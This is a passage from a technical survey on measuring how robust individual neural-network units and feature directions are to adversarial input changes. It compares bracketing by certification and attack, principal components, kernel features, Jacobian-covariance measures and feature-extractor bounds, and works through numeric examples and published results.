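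Brackets can also reveal mistakes, because a certified rate can't be higher than the attack rate, the share of cases that survive an attack on the same test. Another test on GPT-2's layer 0 checked whether a head keeps at least 20% of its attention on a chosen token. At a budget of 0.001, the certified rate was 95.4% and the attack rate was 89.0%. At 0.005, the rates were 85.4% and 44.8%. According to the paper, the attack succeeded in cases that had certificates. If so, those certificates are wrong. Otherwise, the two rates measure different things and don't form a bracket.

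A head with a high certified rate can still be the better one to remove. The same paper trained a toy model with two heads per layer to find a marked token, a task that required attention to move with the input. In one trained copy, one head's top token was certified in 97% of cases and the other's in 72%, yet removing the more stable head reduced accuracy under attack less. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the more stable head, compared with 78.5% when gradients were used to choose which head to remove.

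### Image classifiers

Brackets for a classifier's final answer are well established. In one test on handwritten digits, Zhang, Weng and colleagues proved that an L∞ change had to exceed 0.025 on average to switch the answer to the runner-up class, and attacks needed 0.086. No one seems to have published such brackets for individual units of an image classifier, although two studies come close.

Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, studied heat maps that show which parts of a traffic sign a small convolutional network relies on. Each point on the map is the sum of the last layer's 16 channels at that position, weighted by the readout weights for the predicted class. They measured how large an L∞ change to the image must be to alter the set of 15 strongest points. Attacks typically needed a change about five times as large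 as the certified distance, with median ratios of 4.7 and 5.0 for two kinds of sign. These medians exclude nine of the 200 images, which had ratios of 20 or more.

If single units had brackets this wide, we could not tell which of two units is more robust for most pairs. Suppose the attack distances for a layer's units are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of ten, and each certified distance is a fifth of the attack distance. We can then order two units only if their attack distances differ by more than a factor of five, which is true of about 9% of pairs. If each certified distance were half the attack distance, we could order about 49% of pairs.

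In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to find circuits, which are groups of units or convolutional channels that can stand in for the whole network. Their algorithm removes one component at a time and restores it if the remaining circuit's class scores differ too much from the network's. When they checked this only on sampled inputs, the resulting circuits stayed close to the network for every small input change in just 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When they required a proof at every step, all the circuits stayed close and were only slightly larger, but the search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second. Whether the algorithm keeps a unit depends on which others it has already removed, so the result isn't a score for that unit.

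Gu and colleagues' method already computes much of what is needed for single-unit brackets. To bound the heat map, it first computes a lower and an upper bound for each of the 16 channels at all 576 positions, though the paper reports only the combined map. The procedure takes about a minute per image on their small network. Running a separate attack on each channel would supply the other end of the bracket.

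## Can a measure that ignores the choice of axes do better?

Putting a bracket around one unit's score limits the errors of search and proof, but the score still depends on the layer's axes. Some researchers therefore let the data or the network determine the directions, so that everyone who analyses the same layer finds the same ones. Some of these methods give the same result after a rotation but not after one unit is rescaled. Others give the same result after so many kinds of change that they can't distinguish a good layer from a bad one.

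### Principal components

The usual way to get directions from data is to compute the principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along it.

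In the two-coordinate example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 0.02, and their covariance is 0.1. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2.005 and 0.015. The first principal component lies 3 degrees from the x1 axis. At a budget of 0.2, its robust usefulness is 0.568, and the second component's is −1.230. If we rotate the layer, the components rotate with it and remain the same functions of the input, so the 45-degree rotation that hid the non-robust feature does not change their scores.

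Rescaling does change the score. If the network multiplies x2 by 10, both coordinates have variance 2, and the first component becomes proportional to x1 + 10·x2. Its robust usefulness is −0.004, down from 0.57 before the rescaling, even though the next layer can undo the change.

Standardizing every unit beforehand removes the effect of rescaling but makes the result depend on rotation again. The first standardized component has a robust usefulness of −0.004 on the original axes and 0.563 on axes rotated by 45 degrees.

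### Robust Feature Inference

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, use principal components to defend a finished classifier. They keep the components of the representation layer that they consider robust and remove the rest from the readout. If u is a component with eigenvalue λ, and β is the list of readout weights for one class, its score for that class is

s(u) = λ · (β·u)²

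The method keeps the K highest-scoring components for each class, and K is normally the number of classes. It then projects the readout weights onto the space these components span, which adds no computation when the classifier runs.

The score comes from a lower bound on robustness. Let φ(x) be the activation vector, let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, and let M be a matrix that transforms the activations. The quantity to bound is the average of the lowest value of y·(β·Mφ(x + δ)) that an adversary with an L2 budget of Δ can produce, where y is now the target value for the class. Singh and colleagues assume that y equals the class score plus independent noise of variance at most σ², and that moving the input by a distance d moves φ by at most L·d. The average is then at least

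βᵀΣMβ − L·Δ·‖M‖·‖β‖·√(σ² + βᵀΣβ)

The first term is the average on clean inputs, which is the transformed feature's usefulness before normalization. The second bounds the damage the attack can do. If M is a projection onto some of the components, its norm ‖M‖ is 1, so the second term is the same whichever components we keep. Maximizing the bound then means maximizing the first term, to which each component u we keep contributes λ(β·u)².

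The score therefore does not measure how far the adversary can move each direction, because it uses one constant, L, for all of them. Singh and colleagues prove that the components they call most robust are also the most informative. This has to be true, because they measure a component's information with the same expression, λ(β·u)².

Suppose two components have variances of 4 and 1, both have a readout weight of 1, and the adversary can shift the first by 3 and the second by 0.1. The scores are 4 and 1, so the method ranks the first higher, even though the adversary can shift it by 1.5 standard deviations and the second by only 0.1.

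The score is a better guide when the adversary can move the activations equally far in every direction, because a larger variance then means a smaller normalized shift. The adversary can do this in the original two-coordinate example, where the features are the inputs themselves. The classifier x1 + 10·x2 has component scores of 4.52 and 1.48. With Gaussian noise, removing the second component raises accuracy under attack from 49.7% to 79.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 92.1% to 84.3%. But if the network has multiplied x2 by 10, the same classifier has scores of 6 and 0. Removing the second component then changes nothing, and accuracy under attack stays at 49.7%.

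Singh and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked each modified network directly, which is the right test of a defence. They also tried the resulting adversarial images on the original network, as the last column shows:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, original → modified | Under its own attack, original → modified | Original network on images made to fool the modified one |
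|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial training with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 85.2% → 84.9% | 40.1% → 42.3% | 3.9% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% | 51.7% |

Each adversarially trained network gains one or two points when judged by its own attack. But the last column shows that some of the attacks on the original networks were poor. The network trained with the Carlini-Wagner loss seemed to keep 40.1% accuracy, yet images made for a different network reduced it to 3.9%. This is evidence that PGD missed many adversarial examples for the original network, so the measured gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing components. Singh and colleagues take the result as evidence that their method doesn't mask gradients, but it supports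 that claim less directly.

AutoAttack gives a more reliable comparison. On one strong CIFAR-10 network, reported accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.7%. However, one of AutoAttack's component attacks alone reduced the modified network's accuracy to 60.2%. Because an image counts as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds, the combined accuracy can't exceed 60.2%, and the measured gain is at most 0.7 points. On a CIFAR-100 network, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 31.3%.

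When Singh and colleagues applied the method one layer earlier in the PGD-trained network, accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 36.1%. Their theorem assumes that a linear readout follows the features, but the rest of the network after that layer is not linear.

### Features of the neural tangent kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe avoid a layer's axes by defining features through similarities between images. Their similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, is

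Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w)

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights w. The kernel measures how strongly a small training step on x′ would change the output for x. As Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, explain, the kernel of a suitably initialized network stops depending on the particular starting weights, and stays fixed during training, as the layers become infinitely wide. The trained network's predictions then have an exact formula.

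To get features from this formula, Tsilivis and Kempe compute the kernel between every pair of training images and find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of the resulting matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each training image. In a two-class problem, feature i is

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (Θ(x, X)·vᵢ) · (vᵢ·Y)

where Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training images, and Y lists their labels. The features add up to the network's prediction.

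A case with two training images shows why a small eigenvalue can make a feature fragile. Suppose both images have length 1, their labels are +1 and −1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. For one two-layer ReLU network that Tsilivis and Kempe use, the kernel is 0.5 between each image and itself and 0.318 between the two. The eigenvalues are 0.818 and 0.182. The first eigenvector gives both images the same weight, so the opposite labels cancel and its feature is zero. The prediction comes entirely from the second:

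f₂(x) = (Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂)) / 0.182

The network has to multiply a small difference in similarity by 5.5. If the cosine were 0.99, the factor would be 37, and any change an adversary made to the difference would grow by that same factor.

Singh and colleagues prove a general version, in which an attack changes feature i by an amount at most of order 1/λᵢ. Because this is an upper limit, a feature with a small eigenvalue may still be robust, for instance if vᵢ·Y is also small.

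Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for ten-class digit recognition and for telling cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10. They measured usefulness as the accuracy of a feature used alone as a classifier, and robustness as its accuracy after a one-step attack on that feature:

x̃ = x − y·ε·sign(∇fᵢ(x))

Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. The leading ones looked similar across seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features were useful on clean images but not robust, and looked random to people. A longer search might have broken some of the features that survived the one-step attack.

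Tsilivis and Kempe then ranked the features by robustness and built classifiers from only the most robust ones. This made the classifiers somewhat more robust on cars and airplanes. On the digits, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness, and they concluded that robust features from ordinary training are probably not enough.

Their definition of robustness may explain part of this failure, because it counts a feature as robust if its accuracy under perturbation is clearly above zero. Suppose we have three features and three images, and we perturb each image once. After the perturbation, each feature is right on only one image, and that image is different for each feature. Each feature then has an accuracy of 33%, so each counts as robust. But if y·f is +1 where a feature is right and −1 where it is wrong, the three values add up to −1 on every image, so the sum of the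 features always has the wrong sign.

Adversarial training seems to produce different features instead of selecting from the old ones. Tsilivis and Kempe found that in the first few epochs, it changed a finite network's kernel more than ordinary training did, and then the kernel settled. The 20 largest eigenvalues also accounted for more of the kernel than they did after ordinary training.

Rescaling can change these finite-network kernels. Rescaling a unit v·ReLU(w·x) by α multiplies the derivative with respect to v by α and divides the derivative with respect to w by α. This multiplies one part of the kernel by α² and divides the other by α², so the eigenvectors can change even though the network's outputs don't. In the infinite-width kernels, the rule for setting the initial weights fixes the scale. But those kernels describe very wide networks trained with small learning rates, and an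 ordinary classifier's kernel changes during training.

### Measures of a whole layer

Another approach is to measure how the whole activation vector moves. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the input, so a small input change δ moves the activation vector by approximately Jδ. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches changes along a specific set of perpendicular input directions. The largest singular value multiplied by ε is approximately the furthest an L2 adversary can move the vector.

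*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero in a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. This helps explain why random noise is such a weak attack. If a layer responded equally to 15 input directions and not at all to the rest, a random change would typically have only 7% of its length in those 15 directions (the square root of 15/3,072), while an adversary could put the entire change there.

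Rotating a layer doesn't affect its singular values, but rescaling a unit does. In the two-coordinate example, J is the identity matrix and both singular values are 1. Multiplying x2 by 10 changes them to 10 and 1.

Similarity indices compare a layer's clean activations with its attacked ones. A common choice is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which in its linear form is

CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖Σ‖ · ‖Σ′‖)

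Here Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices of the clean and attacked activations, C holds the covariances between the two sets, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets match apart from a rotation, a shift and an overall change of scale. (Tsilivis and Kempe use the same kind of ratio, without centring, to track how the kernel changes in training.)

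CKA can stay close to 1 even when an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy to chance. Suppose the adversary subtracts 0.2·y from x2. This reverses the feature and reduces the accuracy of the classifier x1 + 10·x2 to 50%. But CKA is still 4.02/4.0204, or 0.9999, because the large coordinate x1 dominates every term. If the network has multiplied x2 by 10, the same attack gives a CKA of 0.6. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that a layer is robust.

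### Combining the Jacobian with the covariance

The Jacobian measures how far an adversary can move the layer's activations along each direction, and the covariance measures how much they normally vary along it. Dividing the first by the second gives a measure that stays the same under any invertible linear change to the layer.

Let h be the layer's activation vector and consider the feature w·h. If h is a linear function of the input, a change δ moves the feature by wᵀJδ, which is at most ε‖Jᵀw‖ under an L2 budget. The feature's variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is again the covariance matrix. Its squared shift in standard deviations is therefore

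ε² · (wᵀJJᵀw) / (wᵀΣw)

To find the directions where this is highest or lowest, we set its derivative with respect to w to zero, which gives

JJᵀw = μΣw

The solutions μ are the generalized eigenvalues of JJᵀ and Σ. Each solution w has a normalized shift of ε√μ, and the largest and smallest μ give the worst and best normalized shifts among all the layer's directions.

Now replace h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. J becomes AJ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so the equation for the new weights w′ is

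AJJᵀAᵀw′ = μAΣAᵀw′

If we cancel the A on the left of both sides and write w for Aᵀw′, we get the original equation, so the values of μ are the same. The features are also the same, because w′·Ah equals w·h.

In the two-coordinate example, J is the identity, so each μ is 1 divided by an eigenvalue of Σ. The two values are 66.8 and 0.499, and with a budget of 0.2 they give normalized shifts of 1.635 and 0.141. After the network multiplies x2 by 10, JJᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and Σ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The equation becomes 3μ² − 202μ + 100 = 0, which has the same two solutions.

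| Measure | Original axes | Rotated by 45 degrees | x2 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust usefulness of the first principal component | 0.568 | 0.568 | −0.004 |
| Singular values of the Jacobian | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| CKA under the attack on x2 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.6 |
| Worst and best normalized shift | 1.635 and 0.141 | 1.635 and 0.141 | 1.635 and 0.141 |

The generalized eigenvalues don't depend on the label, so the most robust direction might be useless for predicting it. We can instead look for the direction with the highest robust usefulness, which also stays the same under any invertible linear change of axes. In this example, that direction is roughly x1 + 0.31·x2, with a robust usefulness of 0.572. Since x1 alone has 0.566, x2 adds almost no robust usefulness.

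For a nonlinear layer, J varies from input to input. Averaging JJᵀ over the data gives each direction's average squared shift for very small input changes, not its worst-case shift. The average is the same for a feature that shifts by 1 on every input and one that shifts by 10 on one input in 100 and not at all on the others. Like a gradient attack, it also misses inactive ReLU units, because their derivative is zero.

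Like near-dead units, directions with almost no variance can have very large normalized shifts even if the readout ignores them. Adding a small constant to every variance limits these shifts but makes the measure depend on scale again. With a constant of 0.01, the worst shift in the example is 1.27 on the original axes and 1.63 if the network has multiplied x2 by 10.

Recent work uses similar matrices to measure a layer's effect on the output instead of the input's effect on the layer. *JLD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how similar two images look, builds a matrix from the average squared effect of small activation changes on an image encoder's output. The matrix's eigenvectors are directions ranked by that effect, and the top 64 account for 76.5% of the total. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does the same with standardized activations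 in a physics model. Neither ranking divides by the full covariance matrix. The first is affected by rescaling but not by rotation, and the reverse is true of the second if each activation is standardized separately.

### Near-equal eigenvalues

Eigenvectors are well defined only if their eigenvalues differ. If two directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane can serve as principal components. When the variances are nearly equal, which pair is chosen depends on small random variations in the sample.

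Suppose two directions both have variance 1, and the adversary can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, using unrelated parts of the input. With 10,000 images, sampling error in the covariances is about 0.01, which is enough to rotate the measured components by any angle. The shifts along these components are 0.1 and 1 if the components line up with the two directions, but both are 0.71 if the components lie halfway between them.

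This is a realistic concern for the representation layer. Singh and colleagues found a sharp drop after the ten largest eigenvalues in CIFAR-10 networks. They connected it to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class gather around a single point once the network fits its training data almost perfectly. They compute Σ without subtracting the mean, so it would have ten equal eigenvalues if those ten points were equally far from zero and at right angles to one another, and the classes were equally common. Σ would then determine the ten-dimensional space but not the individual components within it.

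Ties between generalized eigenvalues do less harm, because every direction in the tied space has the same normalized shift, although the choice of direction can still change a feature's usefulness. In the example above, the generalized eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 and correctly identify the robust and fragile directions.

A simple check is to repeat the calculation on separate data. The neutrino study kept a direction only if it reappeared in an independent part of the dataset. If the directions in a group don't reappear individually, we can report the highest and lowest normalized shifts within the space they span.

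### When later layers can undo anything

A measure could also ignore nonlinear changes, since a later layer might undo those too. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) take this approach in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*. They treat the first part of a network as a fixed feature extractor f and ask how robust the best possible classifier built on it could be.

Take two inputs, u and v, from different classes. If an adversary can change both within the budget so that f gives them identical activations, no later layer can tell them apart, and every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues compute the smallest budget at which this can happen:

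ε*(u, v) = the lowest value of max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖) over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ)

If f keeps all the information in its input, the adversary has to make the inputs themselves identical, which takes a budget of half the distance between them. Discarding information can only reduce the budget needed. In one of their examples, f applies a ReLU to each of two coordinates, u is (1, 4) and v is (9, −5). Half the distance between the inputs is 6.02, but a budget of 5 is enough. The adversary moves u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and f maps both to (4, 0).

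For a linear extractor, the answer is half the distance between u and v along the input directions that f doesn't discard. Take the average inputs for the two classes in the running example, (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1):

| What the extractor keeps | Smallest budget that makes the two inputs identical |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2, or any invertible function of them | 1.005 |
| x1 | 1.000 |
| x1 + 10·x2 | 0.199 |
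| x2 | 0.100 |

The measure gives single features sensible scores that rescaling can't change. Its score for the whole layer is 1.005 whichever axes are used, even if the classifier's readout fails at a budget of 0.2.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained to separate two classes of handwritten digits or clothing. In fully connected networks, the lowest possible loss rose after the first linear layer, which has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, and rose again after the first ReLU. Narrower layers raised it more. Convolutions did not raise it before their ReLUs, because they produced more values than they took in. These collisions were hard to find, and missing one makes the extractor look more robust than it is. A version of PGD did much worse than the search that Bhagoji and colleagues designed for the purpose.

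Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, identify a drawback of ignoring so much. An extractor is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same activations, and this framework counts every injective extractor as perfectly robust, however badly it arranges the information. It attributes lost robustness only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. The intermediate layers of convolutional networks are usually much larger than the input, so the framework can't show what each one contributes. Yet those layers do seem to matter, since *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* finds that all layers of adversarially trained networks contribute to robustness, and that earlier ones contribute more.

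To fix this, Wang and Cullina follow the extractor with a random linear projection to fewer dimensions. The projection discards information without favouring any axis, so the adversary can again make two inputs look the same. The budget the adversary needs now depends on how the layer arranges its information. If the difference between the classes is large compared with what the adversary can change, most projections will preserve that difference.

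The projection also makes the result depend on scale again. In the running example, we can project the layer onto a random direction and compute the budget needed to make the two average inputs' projections identical. The median budget over all directions is 0.71 for the original features. It falls to 0.14 if the network has multiplied x2 by 10, because the fragile coordinate then dominates most projections.

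This dependence may be partly justified. A later layer could undo the multiplication, but training doesn't try every possible later layer. Singh and colleagues prove that when gradient descent trains a linear readout on fixed features, it learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first. Multiplying x2 by 10 would therefore make the readout learn x1 + 10·x2 early, instead of starting with a direction close to x1.
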